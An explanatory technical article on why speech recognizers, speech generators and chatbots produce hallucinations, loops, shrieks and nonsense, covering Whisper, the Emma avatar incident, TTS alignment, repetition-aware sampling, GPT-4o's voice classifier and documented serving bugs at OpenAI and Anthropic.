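Two groups have traced Whisper's failures to small parts of its decoder. Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off one head number at a time and found that three of the 20 accounted for more than 75% of the hallucinations on a collection of city sounds.

*Calm-Whisper* then trained only these heads on noise paired with empty transcripts. This reduced hallucinations by more than 80% and raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, by less than 0.1%. The method trains heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, so in a decoder with 32 layers it changes 96 of the 640 heads. The cause is therefore less concentrated than the description "three heads" suggests.

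To find the cause of loops, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to make large-v3 repeat itself. In each layer, they either zeroed the output of self-attention, cross-attention or the feed-forward network, or replaced it with the output from a recording that caused no repetition.

Only cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the sound, had a measurable effect. Changing it in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. One head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of the repetition on its own. These results cover only repetition, and a transcript without loops can still be wrong.

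Zolkepli attributes invented sentences and loops to language patterns the decoder learned, but the two experiments suggest that the failures depend on different parts of the network. Whisper's loops also seem to differ from those of text models, where researchers have linked copying to self-attention. Whisper may loop because the decoder loses its position in the recording and keeps returning to the same sound, but Glazer and colleagues did not test this.

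Whisper's decoder contains the information it needs to recognize when no one is speaking. In one test, a simple classifier that read the decoder's internal numbers separated speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had written words for both. The test used only 800 recordings, and the two groups differed clearly, so the classifier would probably do worse on faint speech in a noisy room.

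*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes a method that shifts the encoder's activations before the decoder receives them. It worked better when the researchers first separated the activations into individual features than when they adjusted them directly.

### Filtering the sound and the text

A simpler solution is to remove silence and noise from the recording before Whisper transcribes it. Programs that do this use voice-activity detection, which classifies each short stretch of sound as speech or non-speech. Barański and colleagues compared two such programs, WebRTC and SileroVAD, with a filter that deletes loops from the finished transcript, along with any phrase on a list of common invented ones. They also tried an optional Whisper setting that skips long silences. The table shows the word error rate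 for speech with other sounds added before or after it.

| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No additional protection | 104.8% |
| WebRTC | 68.3% |
| Skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 39.8% |
| Filtering the transcript | 17.1% |
| SileroVAD | 8.0% |
| SileroVAD and filtering the transcript | 6.5% |

The first rate exceeds 100% because Whisper added more words than the speakers said. A good voice-activity detector removed most of the problem, but a weak one left much of it. Hosted services do not always turn voice-activity detection on, and in Cloudflare's version it is off by default.

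Barański and colleagues left "thank you", Whisper's most common invented phrase, off the filter's list because people often say it. They suggest adapting the list to the job, for example by removing every "subtitles by" credit from transcripts of a doctor's speech. Zolkepli found that on real recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on a much longer list. About a fifth of the outputs also matched on recordings with speech, so deleting such phrases is safe only when the recording is already known to contain no speech.

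### Training a model to write nothing

Developers can also train Whisper on noise with an empty transcript as the correct answer. The Malaysian group Mesolitica included such examples when it adapted Whisper to Malay. The adapted model produced far fewer words during silence, but it also left out a lot of real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, it produced no text for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase.

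Zolkepli, who works at the Malaysian company Scicom, argues that a model needs to train on both noise and speech that contains the phrases Whisper tends to invent. He collected these phrases and used speech synthesis to create 22,845 training clips of them. A model that trains on both has to learn to write "thank you for watching" only when a voice says it.

He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the model trained with the phrases invented words for fewer of the recordings without voices, and in 32 it recognized real phrases better. The table compares the strongest result with those of earlier models.

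| Model | Words written in silence | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Mesolitica's Malay model, based on turbo | 16.7% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Zolkepli's best model | 2.4% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The improvement on silence is less certain than it appears because the test had only 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single clip. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, the best model still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose, from 0.305 to 0.398. The training phrases and most of the test phrases came from the same synthetic collection, so the recovery rate may be lower with real speakers.

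### Newer recognizers and the blank token

Some recognizers can output nothing at every step. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from 2006, the model assigns each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a special blank token. The program merges neighboring duplicates and deletes the blanks, so "_ h h _ i _" becomes "hi" and "_ _ _ _" becomes an empty transcript. The probability of a transcript $y$ is the sum over all the sequences $\pi$ that reduce to it:

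$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the sound and $T$ is the number of slices. Each choice depends on the sound and not on the text so far, so self-reinforcement cannot occur. The transcript also cannot contain more than $T$ tokens. But the model cannot use earlier words to resolve an unclear one. Radford and colleagues suggested training a CTC version of Whisper to find out how much Whisper's decoder helps and hurts.

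Nvidia's Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, from 2025, uses a related design called a transducer. It can also output a blank at each step, but its output depends on the previous text. A blank token makes silence easy to represent, though a model can still transcribe a noise as a word.

Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 uses a decoder like Whisper's, but Nvidia added non-speech audio to the training data to reduce hallucinations. Across the 25 languages it covers, Canary has an average word error rate of 8.1%, compared with 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. Alibaba's newer Qwen3-ASR can report that a recording contains no speech. Whisper also has a no-speech token and still invents text, so the token is useful only if training makes it reliable.

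A more powerful language model does not necessarily help. Qwen2-Audio, from 2024, combines Whisper's encoder with a large text model. Glazer and colleagues gave both systems 700 sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word 21.8% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 35.8%. These are ordinary recognition errors, but they show that the larger text model relied more on which words usually come next.

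Developers train many newer systems on transcripts generated by Whisper. They first remove the obvious hallucinations, so the training data rarely includes a silent recording paired with the correct, empty transcript. Zolkepli argues that a new model can therefore inherit Whisper's tendency to invent text during silence, even from clean data. This is plausible, but he tested only Whisper and models adapted directly from it, so his results do not show how often Parakeet, Canary or Qwen3-ASR do the same.

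## Emma and other speaking models: from repeated sounds to shrieks

Programs that generate speech have most of the same problems as programs that transcribe it, and a wrong token can also damage the voice itself. The best-known case is Emma, a talking avatar from Nuance Labs that broke down in late 2026 while repeating the letter A. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but failures in earlier speech systems are much better understood and help narrow down the possible causes.

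### The Emma video

Nuance Labs introduced Emma on November 9, 2026, after 18 months of research. Users talk to it in a video call, where it has the face and voice of the actress Courtney Goffney, who licensed her likeness to the company. IBTimes UK describes the underlying model, Nuplex 1.0, as full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. According to *PersonaPlex* (2026), half-duplex models do not listen while they speak and need a separate mechanism to manage conversational turns.

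The video lasts about 80 seconds. According to Hindustan Times, a woman asked Emma to say "A" 100 times without pauses or punctuation to find out whether she was talking to a person or a machine. Emma first responded with a joke about the number of repetitions and a question about what it would get in return, but it eventually complied, starting calmly and at a steady pace. After 30 to 40 repetitions, the voice sped up, the letters blurred together, and the speech turned into shrieks and something like laughter. Ameesha S (2026), in *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter*, also describes random, unintelligible words before the laughter. The face changed too, with exaggerated mouth and eye movements that no longer matched the sound.

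The clip began circulating on X around November 30 and then spread to TikTok and Instagram. On December 1, the Bolivian broadcaster Red Uno reported in *¡De terror! IA pierde el control al intentar repetir la letra "A" 100 veces* (2026) that Emma spoke normally again at the end and said, laughing, that it had lost count at around 40. Most of the coverage leaves this out. If it is accurate, the model recovered within the same conversation, which a text model stuck in a locked loop cannot do. The remark about losing count is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible excuse without any record of what went wrong.

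Nuance Labs lists Emma's weaknesses on its website. Creative Bloq reports that they include counting the letters in words, coping with long pauses and singing. IBTimes UK adds that Emma may interrupt people, and that its lip movements and gaze can look unnatural. Screaming is not among these weaknesses. Press reports from early December contain no confirmed explanation from Nuance Labs, and Creative Bloq points out that the company might not have one.

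### Possible explanations

Antonio Tabet, who shared the clip on X, suggested that repeating a sound too many times can destabilize a voice model and make it reproduce unusual acoustic patterns. If he is right, Emma's breakdown would be related to the text loops, provided that Nuplex generates speech token by token. Descriptions of the company's work from before Nuplex 1.0 suggest that it does, though the design may have changed since. Natarajan (2025), in *How Nuance Labs is Building AI's EQ*, wrote for the investment firm Accel that the company compresses video of people into tokens and extends the architecture of language models to sound and images. KPQ's *Seattle-Based Startup Developing AI That Can Understand Emotion* quotes the technology site GeekWire's description of models that mimic human behavior "one frame or token at a time".

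If it has not, every A that Emma speaks becomes part of the context for the next one. Unlike written copies of a letter, spoken copies differ a little in length, pitch and loudness, and a model that continues patterns could also continue a trend. If each A were 2% shorter than the one before, it would be about half its original length after 35 repetitions. Such drift could explain why the voice sped up before it broke down, and why the breakdown took 30 or 40 repetitions, but this is a guess. The false attention sinks that derail some text models are an even less certain explanation, because they arise from long runs of identical tokens and the tokens of 40 spoken letters probably vary.

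Another suggestion, from the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano as summarized in HeadTopics' *La IA Emma pierde el control al repetir la letra A*, is that Nuplex learned from varied, natural conversation, which is very different from the same sound repeated without a pause. This is compatible with the drift explanation, since the model would have little training to help it correct the drift when the speech is unusual.

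Creative Bloq mentions a third idea, which it says is unclear, that the model looked for the fastest way to say 100 As and settled on laughing. This does not explain the screams, and there is no evidence that Nuplex tries to finish its tasks quickly. A more ordinary explanation for the laughter is that people laugh when they give up on a silly request. Emma had already joked about this one, so part of what viewers heard may have been a normal imitation of a person, mixed with a real failure of the voice.

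A few experiments could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition causes the breakdown | Ask for 100 As, then for 100 different syllables, both without pauses | Only the repeated letter fails |
| Any unnatural speech causes it | The same comparison | Both fail |
| Each copy drifts further from normal speech | Replace the earlier copies in the context with the first, clear ones | The voice stays normal |
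| The laughter imitates a person giving up | Make the same request in a serious conversation | The laughter disappears |
| The sound tokens were fine, but their conversion to sound failed | Convert the saved tokens again | The new recording is clear |

Users can run the comparisons that need only a request, but the others require access to the model. Each experiment would need many attempts, because a single video does not show how often the request causes a breakdown or whether Emma sometimes reaches 100.

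Borodin and colleagues found that programs that read text aloud also fail on repeated phrases, which gives the repetition explanation some support. However, those programs have a finished text to follow, and their best-understood failures come from losing their place in it.

### Losing the place in a text

Google's Tacotron 2, which Shen, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2017, was one of the first neural systems to produce speech that listeners rated almost as highly as recordings. An encoder turns each letter $j$ of the text into a list of numbers $h_j$. A decoder then generates the sound in short slices. For each slice $t$, attention decides which letters matter and combines their lists:

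$$c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ add up to one, and the decoder uses the weighted sum, $c_t$, to produce the slice. When the model works properly, the largest weight moves steadily from the first letter to the last. The match between slices and letters is called the alignment.

The formula doesn't require the weights to move forward through the text. If the weights jump ahead, the program skips words; if they jump back, it repeats words; and if they stay on one letter, it drones. The decoder also has to predict when the speech is over, and if the attention never reaches the end of the text, the program may keep producing sound until it reaches a time limit.

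A row of identical letters is particularly difficult. The encoder's lists for two As differ only because their surroundings differ, and in the middle of a long row the surroundings are nearly the same. Attention based only on the content of the lists then can't reliably distinguish the 40th A from the 41st. Tacotron 2 therefore also uses the attention's position in earlier slices, which helped a great deal. In a check of 100 sentences, Shen and colleagues found no repeated words and one sentence with skipped words, though the program failed to stop correctly on the longest input.

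In *FastSpeech* (2019), Ren, Ruan and colleagues tested speech models on 50 sentences chosen for their difficulty. Tacotron 2 skipped or repeated words in 24% of them, and a similar system built on a transformer did so in 34%.

FastSpeech itself made no such errors on the 50 sentences, because it does the alignment without attention. A separate part of the network predicts how many slices each speech sound should last. For the word "cat", it might predict 6, 12 and 7. The program copies the list for each sound that many times, which gives 25 lists in the right order, and generates all 25 slices together. This covers every sound once and fixes the total length in advance. Given a text with 100 As, such a program would assign a duration to each one.

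The method needs a complete text before it starts. A conversational model that generates its words as it speaks has no such text, so it has to keep count as it goes. Counting letters is one of the weaknesses that Nuance Labs acknowledges.

### Loops and silence in sound tokens

In 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E brought back step-by-step generation. It could imitate a voice from a three-second sample, but the old alignment problems returned. VALL-E uses a codec that divides each second of sound into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes. An autoregressive model generates the first code of every slice, and a second model then fills in the other seven. The autoregressive model has the text in its context, but it has to learn to track its position in that text.

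In *ELLA-V* (2024), Song, Chen and colleagues list the consequences as repeated, transposed and missing speech, and endless silence, especially under greedy decoding. A model easily falls into silence because one silent slice resembles the next, so the same token is nearly always a good prediction. If the model gives another silent slice a probability of 99%, a pause lasts 100 slices on average, or 1.3 seconds. At 99.9%, it lasts 13 seconds. At either probability, greedy decoding or top-p sampling at 0.9 always picks silence, so the pause never ends, like the text loops that Chen and Wang studied.

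Repetition penalties are a poor remedy for loops in speech. A vowel that lasts a fifth of a second covers 15 of VALL-E's slices, and many of those slices may need the same token. A penalty strong enough to end a loop could also cut the vowel short.

VALL-E's successor, VALL-E 2, uses a method called repetition-aware sampling instead. Microsoft's researchers described it in 2024. For each slice, the program does the following:

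1. It draws a candidate token with top-p sampling.
2. It counts how often this token occurs among the last $K$ tokens and divides the count by $K$.
3. If the result is below a set threshold, it keeps the candidate.
4. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and draws again from the full vocabulary, without top-p.

The share in the second step is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} [c_{t-k} = \hat{c}_t]$$

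where $\hat{c}_t$ is the candidate, $c_{t-k}$ is the token $k$ slices earlier, and the bracket equals one if the two are the same and zero otherwise.

Suppose the model has been silent for ten slices and gives another silent slice a probability of 96%. With top-p at 0.9, silence is the only candidate. If $K$ is 10, then $r$ is 1, so the program draws again from the full vocabulary, with a 4% chance of choosing something other than silence. Over 75 slices, the chance of breaking the silence at least once is about 95%. The repeated token keeps its original probability, so a vowel that should continue usually does.

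The method gives the model a chance to leave a loop but doesn't lower the probability of the repeated token. If the silent token had a probability of 99.9%, the chance of leaving within a second would be only about 7%. The second draw can also pick a token from the unreliable tail and add a stray noise. A window of ten slices covers only 0.13 seconds of VALL-E's sound, which is enough to detect a held tone or silence. A spoken letter usually takes longer, so the check could miss a model that repeats "A" in slightly different ways.

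In *RALL-E* (2024), Xin, Tan and colleagues restored the alignment. They had the model predict the pitch and duration of each speech sound first, then used the durations to keep its attention near the right part of the text. On sentences that were difficult for VALL-E, this lowered the error rate from 68% to 4%.

### How well newer systems cope

Several developers measure robustness on a set of about 400 difficult Chinese sentences that ByteDance published with its Seed-TTS system. Many contain repeated words or tongue twisters. A speech recognizer transcribes the generated speech, and a program counts the wrong, missing and added characters. Du, Wang and colleagues compared several systems in *CosyVoice 2* (2024):

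| System | Errors, ordinary sentences | Errors, difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS | 1.12% | 7.59% |
| CosyVoice | 3.63% | 11.75% |
| MaskGCT | 2.27% | 10.27% |
| F5-TTS | 1.56% | 8.67% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.45% | 6.83% |
| CosyVoice 2, streaming | 1.45% | 8.08% |

Every system made at least three times as many errors on the difficult sentences. The systems included MaskGCT and F5-TTS, which do not generate speech one slice after another, so self-reinforcement cannot be the only reason repeated text is hard to speak. Every error figure also includes the recognizer's own mistakes.

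The last two rows are the most relevant to live conversation. CosyVoice 2 uses repetition-aware sampling. When given the whole text, it makes fewer errors than the other systems on difficult sentences, though Seed-TTS does better on ordinary ones. In streaming mode, it starts speaking before it has all the text. This made no difference on ordinary sentences but raised the error rate on difficult ones from 6.83% to 8.08%. A newer version from December 2025 reached 5.44% on difficult sentences after reinforcement learning, which is still several times its rate on ordinary ones.

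These averages do not show how often the speech fails completely. A system that gets one character wrong in every sentence can have the same score as one that reads most sentences perfectly and produces only screams for the rest.

Tests of conversational models tend not to measure how often they loop or babble. Siegel's *Real Speech Breaks AI (And What We're Doing to Fix It)* describes one such test, the company Scale's Audio MultiChallenge, in which models hold spoken conversations of two to eight turns. It checks whether they keep following an instruction, avoid contradicting themselves, cope with a speaker's corrections and remember details found only in the audio. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 54.7%, while GPT-4o Audio Preview scored 25.4%. Models often dropped instructions even in short conversations, which is a reason to doubt that they could keep to a request for 100 repetitions.

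### GPT-4o and the user's voice

A speaking model can also produce clear speech in the wrong voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode at the time, describes rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In a recording from OpenAI's testing, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

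The most likely reason is that the user's speech is part of the model's context. A model that learns to continue recorded conversations has to learn that the next sound may come from either speaker, and if it predicts the wrong speaker, it can continue speaking as the user. Some products rely on the same ability to copy a voice. Nvidia's PersonaPlex, for example, takes its voice from a short recording supplied by the operator, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia releases open model PersonaPlex*.

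To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model with its preset voices, recorded with actors, as the examples of correct output. It also built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking. If they do not match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

In OpenAI's own evaluation, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about 4% to 5% of its flags were false alarms. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use, where unwanted imitation is much rarer. OpenAI accepted some needless interruptions to miss as few imitations as possible, which is reasonable when an imitation could be mistaken for something the user said.

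The classifier checks whose voice is speaking, so it may let nonsense through if the voice matches the preset one. ChatGPT was still stuttering and babbling in the videos that Weedston described in 2025. It is hard to guess whether the classifier would have stopped Emma's shrieks, since a scream may not resemble the preset voice.

### Why live speech is hard to filter

Older voice assistants made filtering easier because they worked in stages. One model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Brebner (2026), in *Crossing the Uncanny Valley with Nuance Labs*, compares this to a relay race in which each handoff adds delay and makes the avatar seem less alive. Brebner's firm has invested in Nuance Labs, but the description of the delay is fair. Brebner does not mention that the handoffs also let the operator check the full text of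 the reply for loops or nonsense before anyone heard it. A model that goes directly from sound to sound doesn't allow this check unless it also produces text, as Moshi does, and even then the voice can go wrong while the text is correct.

A filter can hold back the sound while it checks, but users notice the delay. Nvidia reports that PersonaPlex takes 0.07 seconds to switch between speakers, compared with 1.3 seconds for Google's Gemini Live. Suppose a filter counts a two-second phrase as a loop once it has occurred three times. To stop the user from hearing the loop, it would have to hold back six seconds of sound, more than 80 times PersonaPlex's delay. If it lets the sound through immediately, it can only cut the loop short. It also can't retract a scream the user has already heard, whereas a chat program can at least delete a bad paragraph from the screen.

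Loops are also harder to detect in speech than in text. In text, a program can compare tokens directly or measure how well a passage compresses. Two spoken versions of the same word usually have different tokens, so an exact comparison may miss the repetition. Speech also has more tokens to compare, since one second takes 100 tokens in the codec Mimi but only three or four as text.

The operator could transcribe the speech and check the transcript. This works for repeated words, but transcription takes time, and the recognizer may turn a shriek into a fluent sentence, as Whisper does with other noises. Checking the sound itself avoids this error but has to allow for unusual sounds that belong in a conversation. People laugh, sing, draw out vowels and say "uh-huh" repeatedly while they listen, and PersonaPlex is trained to say "uh-huh" in the same way. In one of Nvidia's demonstrations, it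 plays an astronaut during a reactor meltdown, with stress and urgency in its voice. A filter would have to let agitated speech like this through and still catch the start of a breakdown like Emma's.

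## ChatGPT, Claude and Grok: nonsense caused by the serving system

If Emma's shrieks arose when the program converted audio tokens to sound, the model itself may have worked correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented comparable faults in their text chatbots. A trained model is a very large set of numbers. To get an answer from it, a serving system has to send the request to a suitable machine, do the arithmetic, pick each token and turn the tokens back into text. A mistake in any of these steps can produce nonsense even if nothing is wrong with the model.

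### ChatGPT in February 2024

In February 2024, ChatGPT was giving users incoherent answers, such as a description of a computer as "a mouse of science". OpenAI's status page entry, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), records that the company announced at 11:40 p.m. on February 20 that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. By 12:59 a.m. it was monitoring the situation, and at 7:14 a.m. it said ChatGPT was operating normally. The log covers about seven and a half hours, but the bad answers began before OpenAI opened it and may have stopped well before 7:14.

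OpenAI (2024) blamed a bug introduced by an optimization and gave one sentence of technical explanation: "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations." Inference means running a trained model. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or computing a softmax, on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. Engineers tune kernels to particular chips and arrangements of chips because faster kernels make answers cheaper. A kernel can therefore work on one machine and fail on another, so the same question could get a normal answer from one server and nonsense from the next.

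OpenAI also gave a simpler explanation, that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", where the numbers stand for tokens. The error may have been in a token's identification number. Neighboring numbers can belong to unrelated words, so a small error would replace the intended word with an arbitrary one. Or the kernels may have miscalculated the logits, which would make unsuitable words more probable. OpenAI has documented that the kernels were faulty, but which operation went wrong is a guess.

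### How an error in a score changes the word

An error in one token's logit changes that token's odds as a presence penalty does, except that it can also raise them. An error of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the earlier example, "She put the kettle on the", the word "moon" had a probability of 1.2%. An error of 3 multiplies its odds by about 20 and raises its probability to 19.7%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 excluded "moon" before the error but would now keep it, because it uses the faulty probabilities to choose which tokens to keep.

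Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. An error of 0.01 changes a token's odds by 1%, which affects greedy decoding only when two tokens are almost equally probable, and then either token would usually make sense. Incoherent output requires larger errors, or a fault that turns a small discrepancy into a large one. Anthropic found such a fault in Claude.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

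Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, users began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time:

| Fault | Began | Models | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix released September 4, in place on Anthropic's own service by September 16 |
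| Corrupted token probabilities | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Change reversed September 2 |
| Compiler fault in token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change reversed September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault involved servers that Anthropic was preparing for a new version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens of context. From August 5, the routing system mistakenly sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes work among servers, unintentionally sent them many more short requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

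Even a low error rate can affect many people, because each of them sends many requests. At 0.8%, a user who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent. Claude's errors were not independent, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some users got a long series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was much less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

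Anthropic does not explain why servers configured for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests. It calls these answers "degraded" but gives no examples of incoherent text. The routing error and its scale are well documented, but the evidence that it produced nonsense is weaker than for the other two faults.

### Thai words in English answers

The evidence of broken output is clearer for the second fault. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. An English answer could contain Chinese characters or the Thai greeting "สวัสดี", and code could contain an obvious syntax error.

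This resembles the "moon" example, although Anthropic does not say which calculation went wrong or how large the errors were. It says only that "a small subset of users" who asked questions in English might have seen the Thai greeting. The fault occurred only on Anthropic's own service, where it affected the two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

A single Thai word in an English answer does not necessarily ruin the rest of it. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, presumably because the rest of the context is still in English and about the original subject. This recovery makes the output more useful, but it also makes the fault harder to detect with a test that checks only the final answer.

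### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault came from XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs. A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip, and XLA also changes how the chip carries out some calculations to make them faster. One of these changes occasionally caused Claude's most probable token to disappear from the candidates at a temperature of zero, a problem Anthropic first noticed in December 2024.

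Claude's servers calculated token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers with only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor is built for the more precise 32-bit format, fp32, so XLA converted some operations to fp32 and left others in bf16. Between 25% and 50%, bf16 can represent probabilities only in steps of about 0.2 percentage points. If one token has a probability of 40.12% and another has 40.04%, an fp32 operation ranks the first token higher, but bf16 rounds both to 40.04%, so another operation may pick the second. When operations differed in which token they ranked highest, the most probable token was sometimes removed from consideration.

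Anthropic added a workaround in December. The following August, its engineers worked out why the operations gave different results, rewrote the code that selects tokens, and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a more serious bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

This operation quickly finds the most probable tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across dozens of chips, and an exact search is slow because it has to compare them all. An approximate search can save time by dividing the vocabulary into groups and sorting only the best token from each. If two probable tokens are in the same group, the search loses the weaker one, but it always keeps the most probable token overall. The approximation should cause errors only among unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter.

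With the compiler bug, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the top token. The following invented example shows the effect when the context is "Once upon a" and top-p is 0.999, one of the settings Anthropic describes as typical:

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability after "time" is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| time | 99.0% | 0% |
| midnight | 0.5% | 50% |
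| hill | 0.3% | 30% |
| the | 0.2% | 20% |

If the lost token had a probability of $p_1$, rescaling gives every other token $i$ a probability of

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_1}$$

The fault therefore does the most damage where the model is most certain. If "stove" disappeared from the kettle example, the other probabilities would rise by a factor of 2.9, and the most likely replacement would be "table", which still makes sense. After "Once upon a", the other probabilities rise by a factor of 100, and every replacement is odd. Greedy decoding would not help, because it would always pick "midnight". Computer code contains many nearly certain tokens, such as closing brackets, so a missing top token could easily make a program invalid.

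The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so whether a prompt worked could depend on how many other people were using the server. The result also changed with the operations that ran before and after the search, and with whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

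Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug only in Haiku 3.5. It reversed the change for Opus 3 because users had reported problems consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model.

### Why detection took weeks

A month passed between the first misrouted requests on August 5 and the first fix for them on September 4. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then all three bugs were active and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect the rise to that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

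Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the damage. It ran benchmarks, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. One difficulty with benchmarks is statistical. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the typical chance variation in its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of its answers failed completely, the expected score would fall by only about 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in one run. In the worst hour in August, the fault could have lowered the score by up to 13 points, but only on a test run in that hour through the same faulty routing. The fault would not have shown up in a benchmark run on a correctly configured server.

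Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers. Reading more conversations would not have solved everything, because the compiler bug could disappear when the engineers sent the same prompt again.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k and moved more of the calculation to fp32. It had used the approximation for speed, but found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which would help catch Thai text in English answers.

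More broadly, the company said it had developed tests that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also planned better tools for investigating users' reports without giving engineers wider access to private conversations. Continuous testing on customer-facing servers is probably the most valuable of these changes for catching routing errors, because tests run elsewhere cannot detect them.

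InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program. He thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations of whole answers. His criticism is fair for top-k, whose results a program can compare directly with those of an exact search. But the bug depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, so such a test could still have passed unless it ran on TPUs under realistic conditions.

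Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned whether using three kinds of hardware was worth the effect on development speed and customers. The variety made the investigation harder, but it also limited the damage, because the corrupted probabilities and the compiler fault affected only Anthropic's own service and not other companies' platforms.

### Similar symptoms with other causes

A model can switch to a foreign language in the middle of an English answer even when its probabilities are not corrupted. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex, its programming tool. Codex sometimes changed languages mid-sentence because of a bug in constrained sampling, which allows only tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model then continued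 them in another language. OpenAI estimated that this affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

In the published example, an English explanation of code switches to Korean. The Korean sentence is coherent and gives sensible advice about the same code, whereas Claude's Thai greeting was unrelated to the question. This difference is consistent with the two explanations.

OpenAI's team also tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines that had slight problems. It extended Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team found no single large fault that explained all the complaints. One suspicious difference, two extra line breaks in the instructions sent to the model, had no effect on performance.

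The software around a model can also make it repeat itself, even when the arithmetic is correct. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change to Claude Code released on March 26. To save time and money, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it became "forgetful and repetitive" and made odd tool choices.

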